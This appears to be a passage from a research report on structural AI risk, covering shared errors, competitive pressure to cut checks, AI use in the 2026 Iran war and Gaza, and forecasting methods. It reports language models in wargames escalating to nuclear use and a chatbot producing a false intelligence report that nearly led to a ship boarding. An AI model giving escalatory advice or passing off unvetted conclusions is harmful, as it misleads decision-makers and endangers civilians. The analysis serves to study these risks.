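Simulations can estimate the losses that shared errors might cause, but the results depend heavily on the assumptions. Hatmi, a Cambridge student writing for a risk-management prize, simulated a company of 200 employees who increasingly defer to AI. Average errors fell by 38%, while losses in the worst quarters rose by 56%. The simulation uses a model that bank regulators apply to loans that default together, and it assumes that the AI becomes less reliable in the quarters when a crisis strikes. That assumption produces much of the result. It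 is plausible, since a crisis may not resemble the AI's training data, but the percentages are not forecasts.

### When a rival checks less

Organisations that don't share a model can also make one another less careful. Suppose two lenders compete for 100 borrowers, who prefer a quick answer. If both lenders work at the same speed, each makes 50 loans. If only one uses its tool to approve loans quickly, it makes 80 and the other makes 20. After losses on bad loans, a carefully checked loan earns 0.8 units of profit and a quickly checked one earns 0.6.

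| | Lender B checks carefully | Lender B checks quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Lender A checks carefully** | A earns 40, B earns 40 | A earns 16, B earns 48 |
| **Lender A checks quickly** | A earns 48, B earns 16 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

Each lender earns more by checking quickly, whatever the other does. Both therefore check quickly and earn 30, although each would earn 40 if both checked carefully. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Warning managers about the risks would not solve the problem, because a manager who understood the dilemma would still have to choose speed.

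Rivalry does not always create a dilemma. In this example, it depends on how much a quickly checked loan earns:

| Profit on a quickly checked loan | What happens |
|---|---|
| More than 0.8 | Both check quickly, and both earn more than before |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Both check quickly, and both earn less than if they had been careful |
| 0.32 to 0.5 | Each prefers to do whatever the other does |
| Less than 0.32 | Both check carefully |

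In the third row, each lender needs only a credible assurance that the other will be careful. Even in the second row, both may stay careful if they compete every quarter and each can see how the other works. A lender that speeds up gains 8 units at first but loses 10 in every quarter after its rival follows. Careful checking is harder to sustain if a lender can cut its checks secretly or expects to go bankrupt before its rival responds.

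The table includes only the lenders' profits. If quick loans earned 0.9 units each, neither lender would have reason to regret the change, but applicants they wrongly refused would still lose out. Firms in an industry can therefore be content with a level of checking that is bad for the people they serve.

It is hard to measure how often rivalry causes organisations to cut checks. The Uber engineers described earlier feared comparison with competitors, but they were also under pressure from inside the company. A business that speeds up may be responding to a rival, to its own costs, or to a tool that needs less checking.

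### Language models in simulated crises

Armies have a stronger reason to hurry, because a state that takes an hour to verify a warning may fear that its enemy will act within minutes. Researchers have used wargames to study what language models do under such pressure. In most of these games, the models make the decisions themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about models that advise people.

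*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early experiment in which one model at a time controlled eight imaginary nations. Over 14 simulated days, the nations chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation, most of them even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers warned that their results depended on the details of the prompts. The models also included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now long out of date.

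In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action that could differ from it. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the game occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

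| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% |

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's less extreme choices to that level. No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25% of the time.

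GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. This suggests that time pressure can make a cautious model dangerous, though the number of games was small and the scenarios also differed in other ways.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing advice in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of which concerned escalation in a crisis. Each model answered every version of a scenario five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, though nearly all of GLM's recommended threats rather than use. Gemini recommended not escalating in 58% of answers, more than any other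 model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9%.

All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Two officers who put the same question to the same model could receive different advice and would not know unless they compared answers. The models also differed more on escalation than on arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. Models that make the same mistakes on factual questions may still recommend different responses to a crisis.

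A simulated game may be a poor guide to the advice a model would give in a real crisis. A model may treat the exercise as fiction or play to win. Payne's instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Jensen and colleagues gave their models fixed options and said the format was not meant to reproduce real use. People also take risks in games that they might avoid in life, so a fair test needs to compare models with people facing the same scenario. Jensen and colleagues cite one such comparison, a US–China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

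*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the games also leave out the people who would receive the advice, and it found that simple steps by the user could reduce escalation. A commander might reject an extreme recommendation, or might follow it after months of good advice on routine matters. The experiments give armed forces good reason to test their own systems with repeated questions, different wording and deadlines, but they are much weaker evidence that AI advice would make a real war more likely. The 2026 Iran war, covered in the next section, is a better source on how armed forces use such tools.

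### Different models, joint tests and agreed delays

Using models from different suppliers may do little to reduce shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues read the judgements of 15 models from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the judgements.

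The formula for two reviewers helps explain this. If two models each miss 10% of problems, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Cutting each model's miss rate to 8% while the correlation stays at 0.36 has about the same effect. An organisation should therefore not accept a much worse second model just because it is different. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, firms also hired best when they used the latest models, which were more alike than randomly selected models but also more accurate.

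A reviewer with separate information, such as the child-welfare call workers who had spoken to the caller, may add more than another model.

Organisations can find some of the mistakes their models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, only one of which could be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. A hospital could test its models with paired claims that a dose is above a limit and below it. The method misses every case in which both models confidently choose the wrong claim, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared mistakes.

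Financial regulators already use stress tests to see how banks would cope with a crisis. To detect correlated decisions, they would have to give many firms' models the same scenario and add up the recommended trades or loan refusals. Each of the ten funds in the example could pass an individual test, because selling its own bonds moves the price by only one point, but a joint test would reveal the ten-point fall. The joint test should also cover the loss of a major supplier, because firms with different models may rent computers from the same company. In Hatmi's simulation, spreading AI systems across suppliers and parts of the organisation helped, but it reduced worst-case losses by only about 15%.

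Rivals can also agree on a minimum time for checking. Private agreements between lenders might break competition law, so a regulator would probably have to set the minimum. In the lending example, a penalty of more than 14 units for quick checking would make careful checking the better choice whatever the other lender did. A penalty between 8 and 14 units would work only if each lender expected the other to be careful. The regulator would also have to exempt urgent cases, since delay can do harm.

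States have no regulator above them. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some kind of commitment that people, not machines, will decide whether to launch a nuclear attack. Such a promise does not guarantee time to think, because an officer who approves a recommendation within seconds is still formally in control. An agreed delay would address this, but neither side could easily verify how long the other's commanders deliberated. Physical delays, such as storing warheads away from missiles, would be easier to inspect. However, a state that expected a surprise attack might refuse them for the same reason it wanted fast advice.

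## AI in US military targeting and intelligence during the 2026 Iran war

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, officers used software that helped to find targets and plan strikes. The officers made the decisions, whereas language models made most of them in the wargames described above. On the first day, at least two missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. That spring, US forces also prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had written with the help of a chatbot. Most of what outsiders know about the two events comes from anonymous officials. By late November, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the school strike.

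### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to military intelligence. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a system that puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted communications and documents on a single map. In 2024, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. The system then ranks the available aircraft or missiles, and the user can compare them and order the strike from the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

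Maven also gives its users language models, which until 2026 were versions of Anthropic's Claude. Claude can answer questions about the data and suggest courses of action. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cited two sources who confirmed that the military used Claude in the attack on Iran, but the Pentagon has not said exactly how.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. On the first day of the Iran war, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as CSIS says were possible before the system existed. CSIS also says that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. That may be true, but its evidence is about speed and staffing, and the Pentagon has published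 no figures on how many targets were wrong.

The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, says that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 US strikes. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but people could have had longer to check each target, because many worked at once and planners had chosen many of the first targets well before the war.

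The pace still affects how many mistakes to expect in a given period. If one in every 1,000 entries on the target list were really a civilian building, the military would hit one on the first day and 13 in the first month at Maven's pace. At a tenth of that pace, it would probably hit one or two in the first month. Striking all 13,000 targets would then take ten months and lead to the same 13 mistakes unless the military learned from the early ones, which it would have nine more months to do.

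### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security, a website on law and national security, reports that the building was separated from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Workers put up a fence, took down watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. By 2026, satellite images showed these changes, and the school had been online for years. But the records the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied to CENTCOM still labelled the building as part of the base. CENTCOM officers reportedly used those records to produce coordinates for the strike without checking them against recent images.

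A US official told the Associated Press, for *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed targets never found out. The Democratic senator Kaine (2026) wrote in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military had instead kept revalidating the site as a legitimate target. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting, a separate surveillance tool also detected the changes to the site, but its findings never reached the database either.

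Estimates of the number killed range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and AP gives the group's range as 157 to 168. In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered the local official count from 168 to 156, which includes an unborn child. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported at least 175 deaths. The highest figure comes from an Iranian state media count of 168 children and 14 adults, but other reports give 168 as the total for children and adults. Airwars also found that 95 to 111 people were injured.

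The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the Minab strike. President Trump said in June that he did not think American forces had carried it out. But within a week of the strike, the military's first two reviews of the damage indicated that they had, according to Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

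### How much did AI matter?

Within days of the deadly school strike in Iran, many critics blamed AI, and some suspected Claude. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans instead, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The German technology site heise online, in *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, found that a chatbot had apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target, and pointed to outdated data. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision.

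Other reports give AI a larger role. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the military used Maven to identify its most important targets and help choose the weapons. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN's Lyngaas reported that tools such as Claude had searched the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. These reports don't establish what the software displayed about the school or who looked at it. CENTCOM declined to comment when reporters asked in March whether AI had a role in the strike.

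These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A commander can make the final decision and still depend on a recommendation. Even when Maven works as designed, its recommendation can simply repeat an old label from the DIA.

Old data can cause such a disaster without AI, and the officers who prepared the Minab strike could have made their error with a paper map. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said it had meant to hit a military supply office but had located it wrongly, and that its databases did not reveal the mistake because they lacked the embassy's current address. China did not accept this explanation.

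With a tenth of the capacity, planners would have had to leave about 900 of the first day's roughly 1,000 targets for later. Nobody outside the military knows whether the Minab base would have been among the 100 they kept. If so, Maven's speed made no difference to whether the school was hit. If not, the children might have gone home before a later strike, since staff were already calling parents to collect them, or someone might have checked the target's file again. There is good evidence that old data was the immediate cause, while AI's contribution is plausible but unproven.

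### The Chinese ship

In the spring, the US military circulated a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but officials called off the operation after finding that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN revealed the episode in September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*).

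The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Brittiney V (2026) summarises CNN's story in more detail in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, a newsletter that campaigns against AI targeting. In this account, the chatbot combined public shipping data with classified intercepts, and the analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials stopped the operation.

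If that summary is right, the second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers read hundreds of reports and cannot check the evidence behind each one, so they rely partly on a report's format as a sign that trained people have vetted it. A chatbot can produce a report in the same format that nobody has vetted. The AI-written hospital summaries discussed earlier at least described their unsupported diagnoses as possible. It is not known whether the report on the ship contained a similar caution.

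Searching for something very rare also tends to produce false alarms. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons, and a chatbot correctly flags that ship but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 others. Among 10,000 ships, it raises about 11 alarms, ten of them false. An alarm is more likely to be correct if there was already good reason to suspect the ship, but CNN's sources did not explain why the analyst looked into this one.

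The public accounts do not identify the ship, the chatbot or the real cargo. They also do not state whether the analyst checked the chatbot's answer, or why someone examined the report again before the boarding. The reason for that second examination matters most to other organisations. If a routine check caught the error, the military's safeguards worked, though late, but if one officer happened to be curious, the next false report may get through. The catch rate cannot be estimated from this one case, because nobody has counted the false reports that went unnoticed.

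### Which mechanisms appear in the record

The table gives a judgement on how far the public evidence for each case supports the mechanisms described in earlier sections.

| Mechanism | School in Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Using saved time for more cases instead of checking | Suggests it | Silent |
| Over-reliance on the tool | Suggests it, weakly | Suggests it |
| Blame that discourages caution | Suggests it | Silent |
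| Skill lost through using the tool | Silent | Silent |
| Distorted or missing feedback | Shows missing feedback, but no retraining loop | Silent |
| Shared errors | Shows them, from a shared database | Shows them, from a shared report |
| Pressure from rivals | Suggests it, weakly | Silent |

The military had more targets to check and fewer people protecting civilians. Hegseth had cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon created on the instructions of Congress in 2022. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, said the cut stopped the office's work on updating the no-strike lists, which record hospitals, schools and other protected sites. A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of such changes. However, no source shows that the time Maven saved was the reason for the cuts, and Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality" could explain them on its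 own. The lists were already out of date when Bryant worked at the office, and nobody knows whether its staff would have got to Minab before the war began.

O'Connor writes that several news reports, citing US officials, attributed the school strike partly to over-reliance on AI. But in the best-documented mistake, commanders disregarded a tool that was right, which is the opposite of automation bias. The platform that staff used to develop targets had built-in alerts that some of the intelligence was severely out of date, and Cohen's sources said senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". Over-reliance is a more natural explanation for the ship, because the analyst apparently passed on the chatbot's conclusion, but this is still a guess without the analyst's account.

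The commanders' choice resembles the payoff table for blame. Delaying a target to get new images would have immediately slowed the opening attack in view of their superiors, while approving it carried a small risk of a disaster that might never come to light. There is also some evidence that reporting unwelcome findings could damage careers. In 2025 a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director was later fired. One of Cohen's sources said leaders held off on a full DIA review of the Minab strike because they did not want a repeat. A US official said instead that an independent investigation was meant to replace that review. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed any individual, so it is too early to tell whether a junior officer will become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

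Jack Shanahan, a retired general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017, The Decoder reports, he could barely find people for the jobs. The shortage of skilled people began before Maven could have caused it. If a 20-person team does the work of 2,000, far fewer people would get any practice, which could make the shortage worse, but there is no direct evidence of this yet.

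The investigating officer sent a report on the strike to CENTCOM in April, and CENTCOM was still holding it in July. Meanwhile, Cohen's sources said, only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the findings to avoid similar mistakes. The US official said the delay was needed to look further into failures that went back years. By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that does not assess the effects of its AI-supported operations cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

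The shared errors in these cases came from shared information, not from several AI models making the same mistake. If each revalidation of the Minab site relied on the same DIA entry, five reviews provided little more assurance than one. The false report on the ship similarly misled every unit that received it.

The Pentagon also depended heavily on one supplier of language models, Anthropic. In 2026 the two fell out over Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon told its contractors to remove Claude from their military work. Anthropic is challenging this in court. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on other models. No source links this dependence to either event.

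The evidence that rivalry drove the hurry is thin. Cooper said in March that AI helped American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Speed matters when an enemy is moving missiles, but the school had stood in the same place for years, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. The hurry therefore seems to have come mainly from their own plan. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. By July, according to Axios, Cooper was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces in November.

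### Earlier uses in Syria, Somalia and Gaza

The connection between AI and harm is clearer in an earlier case. During the 2019 raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the compound that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept, reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two of them died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. As far as the report shows, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but the detection gave the commander one more thing to judge in the middle of a raid. Without it, the men might have driven past unnoticed.

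Shabibi's investigation in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, mainly covers Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. It found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm there. This challenges the claim that AI has already made strikes more precise, but it cannot show that Maven caused the rise in civilian deaths. In March 2017, Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which could have increased deaths with or without AI.

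A change in the number of strikes can also make death counts misleading. Suppose a force carries out 20 strikes that kill ten civilians, then adopts a tool and carries out 60 that kill 18. Deaths have risen by 80%, but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. The tool might have made each strike safer, or the later targets might have been farther from towns. If the tool also caused the extra 40 strikes, it could have made each strike safer and still increased total deaths. Researchers could learn more by comparing strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same months that did not, but the military has classified which strikes used it.

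The best-known reports of hurried human review come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people were to be militants. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, and that the army knew from checking a sample that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people to attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. This reply mostly concerns what the rules required rather than the practice the officers described.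 Neither account can be confirmed, because the officers were anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the system.

### Changes after Minab

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has also added more public information, which might reveal a school's website, for example, and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own. It also cannot correct the military's official databases, so an analyst who finds an error must still get someone to change the record.

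These changes address the old data directly, and they show that AI can help protect civilians as well as find targets. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so rarely get them. But commanders had warnings before Minab and bypassed them. More warnings will help only if they are harder to ignore. For example, the system could withhold a target until a named officer has looked at recent images and recorded the result. That would slow urgent strikes on missile launchers that are about to move, so those strikes would need an exception.

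Rechecking each target need not have slowed the first day much. If each check took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about a week's work for 13 people. Planners had drawn up many of those targets long before the war, and the school had been visible from above for about ten years.

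## Methods for anticipating structural risk, and how well they do

Before the Minab strike, commanders bypassed warnings about out-of-date intelligence. A computer can flag that kind of problem, but it is harder to foresee a risk that builds up while hundreds of people respond sensibly to deadlines, blame and a tool that is usually right. Writers on AI risk have proposed maps and indices for anticipating such risks. Safety scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s, mostly in power stations, aircraft and weapons. The main doubt about all these methods is whether they can warn anyone of a disaster or only describe it afterwards.

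### Kilian's map of causes

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sorts structural risks by where they begin. Some begin in society. Software developers' strong tradition of publishing their work openly, for example, could spread a powerful AI model before anyone knows how it fails. Others begin with an AI system, such as the algorithms that choose what social media users see and may push them towards more extreme material. The third category is harmful feedback loops. For example, a company releases a model early to stay ahead of its rivals, a government that fears falling behind another state invests more, and the investment speeds up the companies.

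The first two categories resemble a division that Kilian credits to Clarke; Kilian added the loops. Kilian admits that the scheme is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because each interaction sets off others. The screening clinic that shortened its reading times could fit all three categories, because it was short of staff, it had bought software that made shorter times possible, and each improvement in the software led to another cut.

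Kilian also names three driving forces (trust, power and incentives) and traces them through levels from individuals and companies up to states and the whole world. The levels help identify who could act. For example, a hospital can change its own staffing, but only a regulator can stop its rivals from cutting theirs. The forces are harder to tell apart. Kilian classifies a company that skips safety standards because of market pressure under trust, though incentives seem to fit at least as well.

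Much of the framework is still a plan:

| Part | What Kilian produced |
|---|---|
| Categories, forces and levels | A full description |
| Causal-loop diagram | One example with two reinforcing loops and no numbers |
| Risk index | A table of possible variables and data sources, but no scores |
| Simulations | A proposal |
| Scenario mapping and wargames | A proposal |

The index would cover how fast AI spreads, how far businesses and armed forces build it into their work, how well policy keeps up, and how much people depend on it. Analysts would put each variable on a common scale, such as 1 to 100, and could then calculate a total for a country or an organisation. Kilian says it would track the forces behind structural risk, not measure any particular risk.

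A total score can hide an important change in one of its parts. Suppose the four parts count equally and a higher score means more risk. If dependence rises from 40 to 60 while new laws lower the policy score from 60 to 40, the total stays the same, even though staff may have lost skills that the new laws will not restore.

For the simulations, Kilian favours agent-based models, in which a programmer gives simulated people, companies and states simple rules and runs the model hundreds or thousands of times to see what patterns appear. These models can produce results that nobody expected. They can also mislead when the results depend heavily on one assumption, as the losses of Hatmi's simulated company depended on how AI was assumed to behave in a crisis.

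### The reasoning under uncertainty trap

Pilditch's *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (January 2024) makes a more specific argument about organisations that ask language models for advice on large, poorly defined problems. Pilditch argues that people are bad at such problems and want help, but that nobody has shown that the models are any better. Pilditch also describes seven factors that make the resulting damage worse, and illustrates them with a government department that uses a model to forecast world politics.

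| Factor | What happens in the example |
|---|---|
| Problem opacity | Analysts rarely get clear feedback, so they don't notice wrong forecasts |
| Misplaced trust | The forecasts seem plausible and nothing contradicts them |
| Less human capability | The department cuts its slower human analysis, and with it the ability to check |
| More convincing AI | New models sound better without necessarily forecasting better |
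| Widespread uptake | Other analysts and organisations join in for fear of being left behind |
| Similar decisions | Two neighbouring countries receive the same advice to acquire a piece of land, and neither backs down |
| Linked problems | A country isolates itself because of a mistaken pandemic forecast and runs short of food that relied on trade |

The last factor feeds back into the first, because each badly judged intervention makes the world harder to predict. Pilditch expects these loops to make harm grow faster and faster as use spreads.

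A reinforcing loop does not have to run away, however. Suppose each trip round the loop produces a further change that is a fixed share g of the one before. If g is below 1, the changes add up to

total change = first change / (1 − g)

In the bank example above, the riskier borrowers' default rate started 6 points above the average, and g was a quarter, so the gap grew to 8 points and stopped. If g had been 0.9, the formula would give a gap of 60 points, and if g were 1 or more, the gap would keep growing until something outside the loop stopped it. Pilditch's diagram shows which factors affect which others but gives no value of g for any loop, so it can't be used to tell whether a problem will get a third worse or ten times worse.

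### Forecasting results since 2024

Pilditch wrote that there was no positive evidence that AI reasons better than people under uncertainty, and cited a study in which GPT-4 forecast less accurately than people. That was a fair reading of the evidence in January 2024. Pilditch also pointed out that the number of possible futures multiplies with every new variable, and estimated that a very fast computer would need about 3 × 10⁹⁴ years to work through an example with three variables. But people cannot do that calculation either, so a model only needs to approximate it better than they do, which Pilditch accepted was feasible.

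Researchers compare forecasters using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast for an event that occurs scores 0.09. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 in October 2025, better than the typical member of the public but worse than superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), who scored 0.081.

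The gap has since almost closed. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Period | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
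| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) that an AI system had won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, for the first time that same season. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. However, it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate their current level. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social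 and political questions. He withdrew that judgement in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), where he also disclosed work with an AI forecasting company.

The premise has therefore failed for the kind of question these contests ask. An organisation should still be careful about which system it buys, because the combined forecast of all 274 bots in Wilson's comparison scored −12.08, about as far behind the professionals as the best ten bots had been in 2024. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

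*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different objection, that an AI system could do well on ForecastBench by staying close to the price on a prediction market, which reflects other people's bets on the outcome. Contestants see the current price for some questions, and none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten it. The superforecasters did not clearly beat it either, so the objection casts doubt on how much AI systems and superforecasters add to the market, but not on whether they perform equally well.

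Contest questions also have clear answers that arrive fairly soon. Pilditch was mainly worried about problems where the answer is disputed or never arrives, which no contest can score. Conditional questions, such as whether waiting times will fall if a hospital buys a certain tool, lie between these two kinds, and organisations often need answers to them. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) lists them first among the remaining challenges and says researchers still need to learn how far AI's success carries over to them.

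### Which parts of the trap remain

An accurate tool removes much of the misplaced trust and reduces the risk from models that merely sound convincing. Both problems could return if a department that had seen a model forecast elections well began to rely on it for thirty-year plans. Widespread uptake is an advantage if the tool is better than the people it replaces, and Pilditch describes such forces as neutral in themselves.

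Loss of human capability remains a risk even when a tool is accurate, and a better tool may make it worse. The colonoscopy and cockpit studies suggest that reviewers check a reliable tool less and get less practice, although the evidence of lost skill is mixed. The risk from similar decisions also remains. Both of Pilditch's neighbouring countries could receive a correct estimate of the land's value and still end up in a conflict. Accuracy also does not help with linked consequences, such as those for the food supply, if nobody asks the model about them.

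Opacity also remains, because it is a property of the problem, but the contests suggest a way to reduce it. A department can break a large question into smaller ones that it can score within months, and record the model's answers alongside its analysts'. Pilditch argued that organisations can escape the trap with imperfect tools, as long as they know accurately how well those tools perform. Refusing to use a tool also causes errors on questions where it has outperformed the analysts.

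### Perrow, the high-reliability school and Sagan

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the Three Mile Island accident and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought two features made a system prone to disaster. The first was complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways the system's designers and operators do not foresee. The second was tight coupling, meaning that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. In a system with both, small failures will occasionally combine into a disaster, even if everyone is careful. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) connects this theory with structural risk, because in both cases the harm comes from interactions and feedback rather than from one broken part.

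Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complicated and fast, yet have few serious accidents for the danger involved. The high-reliability school attributed this to leaders who put safety first, backups for important people and equipment, constant training, and a habit of reporting small errors. In an emergency, the person who knew most could take charge regardless of rank.

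The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because there had been no accidental nuclear war. Sagan found a series of close calls, some of which safety measures had helped to cause. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

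Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, partly because the military had often hidden or explained away its errors instead of learning from them. A defender of the high-reliability school could answer that the fighters did stop. The absence of an accidental war cannot settle the disagreement, because even at a 7% chance of one each year, there would have been about one chance in 18 of avoiding it for forty years. Near misses provide much more evidence than rare disasters, but only if people report them.

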